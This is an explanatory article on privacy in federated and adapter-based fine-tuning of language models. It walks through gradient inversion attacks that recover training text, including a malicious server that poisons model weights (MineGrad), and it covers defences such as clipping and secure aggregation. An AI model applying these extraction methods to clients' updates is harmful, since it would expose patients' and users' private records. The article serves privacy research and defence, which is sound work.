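# Weight privacy and data privacy in federated and adapter-based fine-tuning of large models

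## Two things to protect: training data and model weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at one kind of work. The examples and the model often belong to different parties, and each may have good reason to keep its part private. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have developed various ways for such parties to train together anyway, which differ considerably in what each party ends up holding.

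Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries in the style of its own doctors. It has 30,000 patient notes but cannot build a large model, while a company that has one lacks patient notes. In the simplest arrangement, the hospital uploads its notes and the company does the training. Commercial services work this way. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) cites OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, which requires clients to upload their data, and adds that some clients will also want to shield that data from the model provider.

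Alternatively, the company can send the hospital a full copy of the model. The hospital then trains it on its own machines, and no notes leave the building. This is the obvious choice if the company has already published the model for anyone to download, but a company that makes its living selling access to the model would be handing over its product.

In the remaining arrangements, neither side gives the other its complete data or model. The company might send only a few layers, or a weakened copy of the model. The company and the data owner might each run part of the model and exchange intermediate results. They might also compute on encrypted values, or put both the data and the model inside hardware that neither can inspect. Each of these options lowers accuracy, slows computation or requires trust.

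One hospital's notes may also be too few. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models tuned by a single data owner scored up to 7% worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than jointly tuned ones. But hospitals can rarely put their records in one place. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, pooling raw records across institutions violates the US health-privacy law HIPAA, the EU's GDPR and the hospitals' own data-sharing agreements, so joint training without pooling is the only viable route. This claim is too strong for one hospital dealing with one vendor under contract, but it explains why the method described in the next few paragraphs is so popular for groups of hospitals.

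### Weights, gradients and federated averaging

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of vectors by matrices. The numbers in those matrices are its weights, or parameters. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes. Anyone with the weights, a description of how the matrices connect, and enough hardware can run the model.

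Training sets the weights. The training program runs an example through the model, measures the error (the loss, ℓ) and works out the gradient: one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step against its gradient,

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w),

where η is the step size, and goes on to the next batch of examples. Pre-training does this over billions or trillions of words of general text, and is the expensive part. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Fine-tuning repeats the same steps on far fewer examples. A gradient depends on the weights and on the example together, so a person who holds the weights and sees a gradient can start asking which example would have produced it.

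Federated learning is the standard way to train on data that stays where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for the text and photos on people's phones. A server coordinates the work, and the participants who hold the data are its clients. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

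1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each client trains that model on its own examples, usually for several passes.
3. Each client sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and begins the next round with the result.

If k clients take part, and they hold n₁, n₂, … nₖ examples (n in total) and return weights w₁, w₂, … wₖ, the new shared model is

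w′ = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

If the hospital joins two neighbours with 15,000 and 5,000 notes, its weights count for 0.6 of the average and theirs for 0.3 and 0.1. If every client took a single step over all its data, averaging the weights would give the same result as averaging the gradients. Longer local training reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with the one-step version.

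McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Clients should therefore start each round from the same weights, so the server sends them all the model. The team wanted to protect users' data, and acknowledged that clients still had to place some trust in the server. Their case for the method did not address whether the model's owner could trust the people receiving it.

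### LoRA, and what both methods leave exposed

Shipping hundreds of gigabytes back and forth in every round is hopeless for most clients, and so is training that many values. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round much of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a team at Microsoft, left each pretrained matrix W alone and trained a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA in place of W. For an input x it computes

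h = Wx + BAx

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a pretrained weight matrix W with W + BA, in practice with a constant scaling factor on BA. W stays frozen, and only B and A are trained. The inner dimension that B and A share is the rank, r, which can be very small. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices 12,288 wide. B starts as all zeros, so tuning begins from exactly the original model. The pretrained model is called the base model, and the small trained addition is called an adapter.

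*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a later variant, gives the general count for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. LoRA at rank r trains r(d_in + d_out) values, while full fine-tuning trains d_in × d_out. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 8, W holds 16,777,216 frozen values, and B and A each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 trained values. LoRA therefore trains 65,536 values, one for every 256 frozen ones. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with matrices of this size. A hospital that adapts two of them in every layer trains about 4.2 million values, which take up about 8 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the base model.

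Federated LoRA tuning exposes the full model to clients even though, as *FISGuard* (2026) describes it, they train and send only the small adapter matrices A and B. A client needs the frozen weights W to compute the layer's output h, and to train the adapter it must also pass the error signal back through the frozen layers. The savings that Hu and colleagues report for GPT-3 match this. The file that stores one tuned version shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, but training memory falls only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the model itself. Running the tuned model also takes the full 350 gigabytes.

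Federated learning keeps the data on users' devices but gives each user a copy of the entire model. Methods like LoRA train few values but require all of the weights. Both facts were already known, but *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) counted them as a privacy failure for the model owner. It required that neither the data owner's labelled examples nor the model owner's model be shared with the other party. Its remedy was to send the data owner a few of the original layers and a weakened stand-in for the rest.

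The problem persists. *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restates it with a third demand, good accuracy when the clients' data differ, and calls the result a trilemma. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) examines protocols in which each client sends only one message. Even with so little communication, every participant normally ends up with the trained model, which rules these protocols out where that model is a regulated or proprietary asset. In the *HE-OFT* setting, the base model is public, and the secret part is the classifier that several organisations have trained on top of it. A model owner therefore need not be a large AI company. A hospital that has tuned an adapter on its own records also owns weights, and those weights may carry traces of the records.

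### How the two concerns differ

Data privacy means keeping the fine-tuning examples, and facts about the people or firms in them, from everyone but the data's owner. Weight privacy means keeping a model's parameters from everyone but the model's owner. Failures of the two have quite different consequences, although the phrase "both parties' privacy", used in some papers, suggests that they are symmetrical.

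Leaked notes mostly harm patients, who signed no contract with the company and had no say in the choice of protocol. Stolen weights first harm their owner, because a competitor gets the benefit of its investment for free. They can also harm the public. RAND argues that securing weights becomes a matter of national security if models become dangerous enough.

Even a small leak of training data can fully expose one person's record. If an attacker recovers one of a hospital's 30,000 notes, the leak rate is only 0.003%, but that patient's note is no longer private. Small leaks also add up over a long training run. Membership inference attacks test whether a given record was in the training data. Kanpak and colleagues cite a case in which, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker identified 25.3% of the true members by combining a client's updates from many rounds, compared with 0.18% from a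 single snapshot.

A fragment of a model's weights may be worth little, since a few layers of a language model can't write discharge summaries. Shi and colleagues therefore measure lost weight privacy by the number of layers the client receives, which in one of their designs is 4 of the 24 layers of a small model. This measure is crude because it treats all layers as equally valuable and doesn't capture how much a compressed copy of the remaining layers would give away, a question they leave for later work. Stolen weights also have uses other than running the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

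Nobody can undo a leak of either model weights or training data. RAND points to one leak, perhaps two, of a model that was then near the top of the field, and calls such a leak irreversible; its sources concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A company can still train a successor, and models in this field lose value quickly, but a patient cannot replace a leaked medical history. Weights are also much easier to keep track of, since a company can isolate them as a single digital object, whereas a fact about a patient can turn up in an update, an adapter or the finished model's output.

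Whether a copy is exact matters much more for models than for data. A paraphrase of a medical note that gives the diagnosis is as harmful as the note itself, but an attacker can build a functional copy of a model, one that behaves like the original, without ever seeing its weights. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models over millions of requests. The agencies say this gave the companies significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. In the same month, OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026). The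 operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain reasoning that OpenAI keeps out of the final answers, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

Hiding the weights does not stop an attacker from rebuilding a model from its inputs and outputs. *SLIP* (2024) splits a model between a trusted and an untrusted machine and conceals the essential weights from the untrusted one, but it makes no claim to prevent this attack. Defending against it, according to the paper, "appears to be a long term research challenge."

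A functional copy is usually less damaging to the owner than theft of the exact weights. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, without restrictions or monitoring, for only the price of computing, which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model. A company that distils the model still has to train its own, and the owner has a chance to notice the traffic, close accounts or degrade the answers. But a protocol that protects only the exact weights offers limited reassurance to an owner who mainly fears a competitor catching up.

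Keeping a model secret is also different from proving who owns it. In *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*, Fan, Gu and colleagues (2025) recommend watermarks, hidden marks in a model, to track, audit and detect stolen copies. A watermark may help the company show that a model on someone else's server is its own, but it does not stop the hospital or anyone there from copying the file.

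### The possible attackers

"Private" means little until one adds from whom. Four kinds of attacker matter in joint fine-tuning.

The **server** receives the clients' updates, so it is the obvious threat to data privacy. In the hospital case, the company would probably run the server, though a group of hospitals could hire a neutral operator instead.

A **fellow client** receives the shared model in each round it takes part in, and can study how the model changes. Fellow clients can also pool what they know. If the three hospitals train once from public starting weights and release the average, two of them can subtract their own contributions from it to recover the third's. Kanpak and colleagues point out more generally that, in such a scheme, all clients but one can together recover the last one's contribution.

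An **outsider** takes no part in training and has access only to the finished model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two levels of access. Someone with a partly compromised device can query the model (black-box access), while someone with full control of the device can read the weights (white-box access).

The **machine owner** controls the hardware that holds somebody else's data or weights. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that model providers renting space in other firms' data centres give up physical control of the machines that hold their main economic asset, and that anyone with access to the same hardware can potentially extract the weights from its memory. The risk is greater on a customer's own laptop or phone, where, as *LoREnc* (2026) notes, the user can readily inspect the memory and analyse the stored weights.

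Each of these parties may be honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but records and analyses everything it receives, according to the standard definition in *SoK* (2024), a review of verifiable federated learning. A malicious party can depart from the protocol in any way. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, notes that a malicious server may alter the parameters it sends to clients, or even the design of the model.

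Many protocols promise protection only against honest-but-curious parties. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume an honest-but-curious server. That is a fair description of how a company with a contract and a reputation ordinarily behaves, but such a server may still store every update indefinitely and try attacks developed later. Collusion makes protection harder. Kanpak and colleagues allow for a server that colludes with some of the clients, provided they all follow the protocol, and for clients that cheat while the server stays honest. They prove that their method cannot tolerate a server that cheats.

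These distinctions barely matter for weight privacy in ordinary federated tuning, because even an honest-but-curious client receives the weights through the protocol and needs no attack to get them. The table shows what each party holds when a model owner runs the server and the clients tune with LoRA, with no further protection.

| Party | Base weights | Raw examples | A single client's A and B | Averaged A and B |
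|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | All | None | Every participating client's, each round | Yes |
| Each client | All | Its own | Its own | Yes |
| Owner of a machine that a client rents | All | That client's | That client's | Yes |
| Outsider | None | None | None | None; only the finished model's answers |

The hospital shares its A and B, which are computed from its notes, while the notes stay with the hospital and whoever owns its machines. In a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning, McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example of how sharing updates can reveal private data. If a model's input is a count of words and the client sends the total gradient over its data, the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues expected denser networks to be harder to attack, though not safe.

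## Recovering training text from shared gradients

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training examples from the gradients that a client would send to its server, an attack that researchers call gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random dummy data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until the gradient matches the client's. The attack worked on the denser networks that McMahan and colleagues had expected, about three years earlier, to be harder to attack.

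This works well for images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and check whether the match improves. Text was harder to recover at first, because tokens are discrete and there are no intermediate steps between "fever" and "cough". *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tested LAMP, one of the best earlier attacks on text, against GPT-2. LAMP recovered about 73% of the words when the client trained on one short sentence, but only 9% when it trained on eight. From the gradient for "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", it produced "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". Based on these results, a hospital could have believed its notes were safe as long as it trained on several at a time.

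DAGER, an attack by Petrov and colleagues, lets even an honest-but-curious server recover whole batches word for word. It exploits the fact that text is made of discrete tokens, which hindered earlier attacks. Because the server knows the model's fixed vocabulary, usually some tens of thousands of tokens, it can test every token in turn.

### What a gradient contains

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, and in Llama 2 7B it is 4,096. Suppose a client's batch has b tokens in total, and stack their embeddings as the rows of a matrix X. The model's first attention layer, which works out how the tokens in a text bear on one another, begins by multiplying X by a weight matrix W:

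Y = XW

By the chain rule, the gradient for W is

∂ℓ/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Y

Each row of the last factor gives the rate at which the loss would change with one token's output. The server sees only the product of the two factors. But every column of that product is a weighted sum of the columns of Xᵀ, which are the client's token embeddings, and the last factor determines only the weights.

The span of a set of vectors is the collection of all their weighted sums. Petrov and colleagues prove that the gradient's columns have the same span as the client's embeddings if b is smaller than d and the rows of ∂ℓ/∂Y are linearly independent. Earlier experiments found that these rows are linearly independent in practice. A span of b dimensions has no volume in a space of d dimensions, so a random vector has zero probability of falling inside it. If a vocabulary token's embedding falls inside the span, that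 token was almost certainly in the batch.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Take a model with three-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four words.

| Word | Embedding (x, y, z) | 2x − y + z |
|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 2, 0) | 0 |
| cough | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| rash | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| nausea | (0, 2, 1) | −1 |

Suppose the hospital trains on the single word "fever", and the gradient at that word's output is (2, −1, 3). The weight gradient it sends has the columns (2, 4, 0), (−1, −2, 0) and (3, 6, 0). The server doesn't receive the numbers 2, −1 and 3, but it can determine that all three columns lie on one line through the origin, and "fever" is the only word in the vocabulary on that line.

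Suppose the hospital now trains on "fever cough", with an output gradient of (1, 1, 0) for "cough". The columns become (2, 5, 1), (−1, −1, 1) and (3, 6, 0). The first is twice the embedding of "fever" plus the embedding of "cough", and the others are different mixtures of the same two embeddings. The columns span the plane 2x − y + z = 0, which the server can calculate from them alone. It then puts each word's embedding into the equation, and only "fever" and "cough" give zero, as the table's last column shows.

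With three words in the batch, the columns would normally span the whole space and every word in the vocabulary would pass the test, so b must stay below d. Even with only "fever" and "cough" in the batch, a word whose embedding is their sum, (1, 3, 1), would pass by accident. Such coincidences are easy to construct with small whole numbers but hardly ever occur among real embeddings, which have thousands of coordinates. Because computers round their results, DAGER's server accepts an embedding if its distance from the span is below a small threshold, 0.00001 for the first layer.

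### From tokens to sentences

This test reveals to the server which tokens are in the batch, but not which of them belong to the same text. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token's embedding before the first layer, so the server can also recover each token's position. Llama models apply position information later, so the server gets only an unordered set of tokens.

The gradient of the second attention layer supplies the rest. By the time a token's vector reaches that layer, it has absorbed information from the tokens before it. In models that write text from left to right (decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama), it has absorbed nothing from the tokens after it. The server can therefore rebuild each text from its beginning:

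1. It runs each candidate opening token through the model's first block of layers and keeps the token if the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient.
2. It extends every surviving opening with each candidate for the next token and repeats the test.
3. It stops when no extension passes.

In the small example, "fever cough" and "cough fever" contain the same two embeddings but would generally produce different vectors at the second layer, and only the true order would pass the check.

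Petrov and colleagues show the effect on a GPT-2 batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens in total. The test on the first layer cut a vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the test on the second layer left exactly the 32 correct ones. The attack is practical on large models because the server never has to compute a full gradient itself.

Encoders such as BERT, which are mostly used to classify or compare texts, are harder to attack. Each token's representation depends on the tokens before and after it, so the server can't check the beginning of a sentence separately and has to try whole sentences. DAGER still recovered nearly all the text from BERT's gradients when a batch held one or two texts, but only 37% of the words when it held eight film-review sentences.

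### How much DAGER recovers

Petrov and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-1, the share of single words that match the original, and ROUGE-2, the share of adjacent word pairs that match. Their three main datasets contain short English sentences, typically 4 to 9 words long in CoLA, 4 to 13 in SST-2 and 10 to 27 in Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for different numbers of sentences in a batch.

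| Dataset | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| CoLA | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2 | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The paper's main result is recovery above 0.99 on both measures for batches of up to 128. Llama 2 falls slightly short of that on SST-2 at 128, with a ROUGE-2 of 0.978, but the difference is too small to protect privacy. GPT-2 fails at the larger sizes because the batch has more tokens than the model has dimensions. Larger models therefore leak more under this attack, though they also take longer to attack. A batch of 128 on Llama 2 took about 1.5 to 5 hours on a single A100 GPU.

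DAGER can recover long texts if the total number of tokens stays below d. In one test with GPT-2, it perfectly recovered a 512-token passage from a European Court of Human Rights case. LAMP scored 10 on the same task.

Most of these experiments assume that the client sends the gradient of a single step, whereas in federated averaging it trains for several steps and sends new weights. Much of the text can still be recovered, because the server can subtract the weights it sent out from the ones it gets back, which leaves the sum of all the local steps. The embeddings entering the first layer stay the same throughout, so each step only adds more weighted sums of the same vectors. After ten local passes over 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, DAGER still recovered 95% of the words from GPT-2. Recovery fell to 84% with a learning rate five times higher, because the inputs to later layers then drift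 during training.

The limit on tokens gives a hospital some protection. If its notes run to 500 tokens each, eight of them nearly exhaust the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. An update sent after every few notes is well within DAGER's range, but a single update sent after training on all 30,000 notes is far outside it. Batch sizes are usually chosen for speed and accuracy, so a hospital may gain or lose this protection without noticing. Petrov and colleagues recommend larger batches, noise, or secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

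### What changes with LoRA

When a client trains a LoRA adapter, the server receives gradients for the small matrices A and B only. The layer computes h = Wx + BAx, so the tokens' embeddings meet A first. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and δᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output for that token, the gradient for A is

∂ℓ/∂A = Σᵢ (Bᵀδᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Each row of this matrix is also a weighted sum of the client's embeddings, so the server can apply the same test. But A has only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, so the rows span at most r dimensions. The test can therefore work only if the whole batch has at most r tokens. With a rank-one adapter in the example above, the server would receive a single mixture of the two words, such as (2, 5, 1), and neither "fever" nor "cough" lies on the line through the origin and that point.

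LoRA's initialization also makes the attack harder. The matrix B starts as all zeros, so the gradient of A is zero at the first training step, whatever text the client used. B becomes nonzero over the next few steps, but the gradient of A still has too few independent rows, so the attacking server has to wait.

Petrov and colleagues tested LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B with a rank of 256 and batches of four Rotten Tomatoes sentences. They trained the adapter for three passes over the data before attacking, and recovered about 95% of the words and 94% of the word pairs. The number of tokens in each batch was well below the adapter's rank.

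Many LoRA adapters have ranks well below 256. Petrov and colleagues call that rank standard for Llama 2, citing one study, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) puts the typical range at 1 to 64, following the original LoRA paper. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-256 adapter trains one value for every eight frozen ones, which gives up much of the saving that makes LoRA attractive. DAGER could recover a batch of two or three sentences at rank 64, but at rank 8 it could fail to recover even a single short sentence.

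### Getting past the rank limit with a poisoned model

Sami and colleagues removed this limit by giving the server more power. Their server is malicious: before training begins, it rewrites the weights of the base model and the adapter so that the client's own gradient will contain its text in a readable form. The client then trains in the usual way. The attack, MineGrad, has five parts:

1. **Label the positions.** The server replaces the model's position codes. Each position gets its own pair of coordinates with values of about +100 and −100, whereas ordinary word embeddings lie between −1 and 1.
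2. **Stop the mixing.** A normal model blends the tokens' vectors more and more from layer to layer. The server sets the weights so that each layer passes the embeddings on almost unchanged.
3. **Aim the adapter.** In each targeted layer, the server ties each of the adapter's r components to the label of one position. The gradient for that component is still a weighted sum of all the embeddings, but the targeted token has a far larger weight than the rest.
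4. **Fix the error signal.** The last layer averages all the tokens, so the loss depends on every one of them. The final classifier predicts the same class with near certainty for any text, which tells the server in advance how large the error will be.
5. **Read off the word.** The server divides the gradient by the known constants, subtracts the position code and looks up the embedding that remains.

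The server also reverses LoRA's usual initialization: it sets A to zero and gives B nonzero values (the paper uses the letters the other way round), so the gradient for A contains embeddings from the first step. If the client's example belongs to the class that the classifier always predicts, the error and the gradient are both zero, and the server picks a different class for the next round.

A single adapter matrix of rank r still yields at most r tokens. But the embeddings now pass through the model unchanged, so an attacker can use different layers to target different positions. With a rank of 4, four layers are enough to recover 16 tokens.

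Sami and colleagues simulated federated learning with 100 clients and five text datasets, including news, restaurant reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers. With 16-token texts and a rank of 4, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on BERT-base and both sizes of RoBERTa, and slightly worse on BERT-large. On GPT-2, MineGrad recovered over 99% of tokens. In the same comparison, DAGER did badly whenever the rank was below 16, the number of tokens in the text.

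Longer texts and larger batches weaken the attack. Recovery on RoBERTa fell to about 79% at 32 tokens, though it improved when the server also replaced the model's word embeddings. MineGrad recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens in every collection with 8 texts in a batch, but between 42% and 52% with 64. These batch figures count individual tokens rather than whole texts. Knowing which words appeared at position five in 64 notes is less harmful than having the notes, but a rare diagnosis or surname would be revealing by itself.

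### Would the client notice?

The poisoned model gives the same answer to every input, so anyone who ran it on a few test cases would notice the problem at once. Sami and colleagues acknowledge that their server doesn't try to preserve accuracy. They assume that clients don't verify the model or watch the loss during training, citing phones that train overnight while charging. They add that the attack needs only one round, so a client that notices afterwards has already exposed its data.

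A phone's owner would probably notice nothing, but a hospital with its own engineers can test the model before training, inspect the weights for blocks of zeros and position codes of 100, and refuse to send anything until the loss behaves normally. If the base model is public, comparing its checksum with that of the published version would expose the changes.

A secret base model is harder to check because the hospital has no reference copy and can only look for suspicious behaviour. That would catch MineGrad in its present form, but Sami and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr (2024), who describe poisoned models that capture training data while still performing well. Feng and Tramèr's attack applies to full fine-tuning. It makes different tokens activate different neurons, which requires an activation function that the LoRA matrices lack. A version that works on adapters and preserves accuracy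 would be much more worrying for hospitals, and Sami and colleagues name it as a direction for future work.

In tests, MineGrad still worked when random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 was added to the gradients and when the smallest 99% of gradient values were removed. Secure aggregation did not stop it either, because the server sent its poisoned adapter to one target and all-zero adapters to everyone else, whose gradients were then zero. Limiting the gradient's size to 1, known as clipping, defeated the attack. This is probably because the large constants in the poisoned model produce enormous gradients, next to which ordinary noise is negligible, and clipping removes that advantage. A hospital can clip gradients on its own machines without any change to the server.

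### Longer texts, larger batches and noisier gradients

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extends the attacks by an honest-but-curious server to batches of long texts, where DAGER starts to mix up the samples. In tests on GPT-J-6B with film reviews of up to 512 tokens, DAGER recovered single reviews almost completely but scored 58 with four reviews in a batch and 32 with sixteen. It merged reviews that began in similar ways and put phrases from one into another.

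SOMP looks for a few texts whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. The server first shortlists plausible tokens, using the separate "heads" that make up an attention layer. It then assembles many candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how fluent the English is, as scored by a language model. For each candidate, the server computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced. It picks the sentence that best explains the client's gradient, subtracts that sentence's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. SOMP scored 89 with four reviews and 76 with sixteen.

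Li and Li label most of these figures ROUGE-L (a measure of words recovered in the right order) in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, so it is unclear which measure they used, but the gap to DAGER is wide either way. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, and SOMP worked in German, Chinese, Italian and French as well as English. Computing power is no great barrier, since a narrow search on a batch of sixteen reviews with GPT-2 took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. However, all of these experiments used full-model gradients, and Li and Li did not test LoRA.

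*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) studies gradients that the client has rounded or deliberately blurred. DAGER's test accepts or rejects each token, and small errors are enough to make it reject every correct one. TIGER instead starts with a random vector, gradually moves it closer to the spans from the first 15 layers, and then looks up the nearest token. Weak signals from many layers can together make up for the lack of a clean signal from one.

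On Google's Gemma 3 4B with single texts of 16 tokens, TIGER recovered 97% of the tokens when the client added slight noise (standard deviation 0.00001) and 71% when the noise was a hundred times stronger. DAGER recovered nothing in either case. On batches of four, storing the gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32 reduced TIGER's score from 99 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero.

DAGER is less fragile than it looks from those zeros. An adapted version in the 2024 paper, which averages over several layers, recovered 74% of the words from GPT-2 at the lower noise level. Petrov and colleagues also reported over 99% for Llama models with 16-bit numbers, in a somewhat different setup. So an attack's failure in one configuration is weak evidence that the configuration is safe.

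TIGER also does not show that noise is useless. With eight texts in a batch, it recovered only 19% of the text at the strongest noise Kalikman and colleagues tried. Their accuracy test suggests a client could add about ten times more noise before the tuned model became noticeably less accurate. They also left out clipping, which differential privacy, the formal method for bounding what an update can reveal about one record, requires in addition to noise. TIGER's results on encoders are a clearer advance. With 16 texts in a batch, it recovered 60% of the tokens, though the batch held only 256 tokens, about half of one hospital note.

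### Images and trainable position codes

Hospitals also fine-tune models on scans and photographs. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked LoRA adapters on vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Images have no vocabulary to test, so the server returns to matching gradients. It uses an image generator trained on similar pictures to keep its guesses realistic.

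LoRA did make this harder. Different images could produce nearly the same adapter gradient, and the reconstructions often had their patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues fixed this by having the server add trainable position codes to the layers, so the client's update also contained gradients for those codes. The codes improved reconstructions by about 10 decibels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, cutting the squared pixel error to roughly a tenth. The gains were 7.8 decibels on faces and 11.7 on cars.

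Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious, since it announces the design openly and the extra codes slightly improve the model. That stretches the term, because a server that chooses a design for its leakage is doing more than studying what it receives, even if every client has agreed to the design. This version is still harder for a client to guard against than MineGrad, since the model works, the loss falls, and nothing in the weights looks out of place. A cautious client would have to ask why each additional parameter needs training.

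### Is sharing only the adapter a protection?

Both Sami and colleagues and Badiya and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that adapter tuning protects clients because the server sees gradients for fewer parameters. The experiments above partly support this, since none recovered text from a small adapter while the server behaved honestly. DAGER succeeded at rank 256, SOMP used full gradients, and MineGrad needed a sabotaged model. A hospital that trains a rank-8 adapter on ordinary notes, using a base model it has verified, is safe from all of these attacks in their published form.

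But the rank condition limits only one method of reading the gradient, and it is a poor measure of how much information the gradient holds. The rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B described earlier has about 4.2 million trained values, or 8 megabytes. A 500-token note drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 fits into less than one kilobyte. An update computed on that note is thousands of times larger than the note, so it is large enough to contain the full text, though this does not prove that anyone can extract it. MineGrad recovers 16-token texts through rank-4 adapters by arranging the same kind of gradient in a more convenient form.

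The protection also depends on settings that engineers choose for other reasons. Either raising the adapter's rank to improve accuracy or reducing the batch size to save memory can make a client's data recoverable. Sending only the adapter is best treated as a way to save bandwidth that also makes attacks harder. It provides no guarantee comparable to a proven bound.

These attacks all also require the server to know the model. DAGER's server needs the embedding table to test tokens and the first block's weights to test their order. Kalikman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the current weights, and MineGrad's server wrote the weights itself. Without the embedding table, the server in the three-dimensional example could not compare words with the plane.

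Ordinary federated learning satisfies this condition because the server distributes the model. An operator that only added up adapter updates, and had never seen the base model, could not carry out the attacks as described. Such an operator would add little protection for an open model, which anyone can download. It could help with a secret model if the company keeps the weights from the operator and the operator keeps each hospital's updates from the company. If the company runs the server, it holds both the weights and the individual updates, and the privacy of its customers' data then depends on its good behaviour or on further protection for the updates.

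## Google's phone keyboard: secure aggregation and differential privacy

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for Android phones. It suggests the next word, completes phrases and corrects typing errors, using small language models that learn from what people type. Gboard is the best-documented large deployment of federated learning.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, used gradient attacks to recover typed words from updates to the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and put them back in order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. Google's two standard defences are secure aggregation, which hides each phone's update from the server, and differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can reveal about any one phone.

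### One round of training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe networks with one recurrent layer and between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, depending on the vocabulary. Google trains a separate model for each language and region. It starts with public web text and then runs rounds of federated averaging on users' phones:

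1. A phone becomes eligible when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. A timer also keeps it from taking part again for several days.
2. The server selects at least 6,500 eligible phones and sends them the current model.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own stored text and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
4. The phone shrinks the update if it exceeds a fixed size, and sends it.
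5. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise, divides by the number of phones and changes the shared model accordingly.

The models that Xu and colleagues launched took between 430 and 3,600 rounds to train. In this basic version, the server can read every phone's update, although the fifth step requires only their total.

### Secure aggregation with three phones

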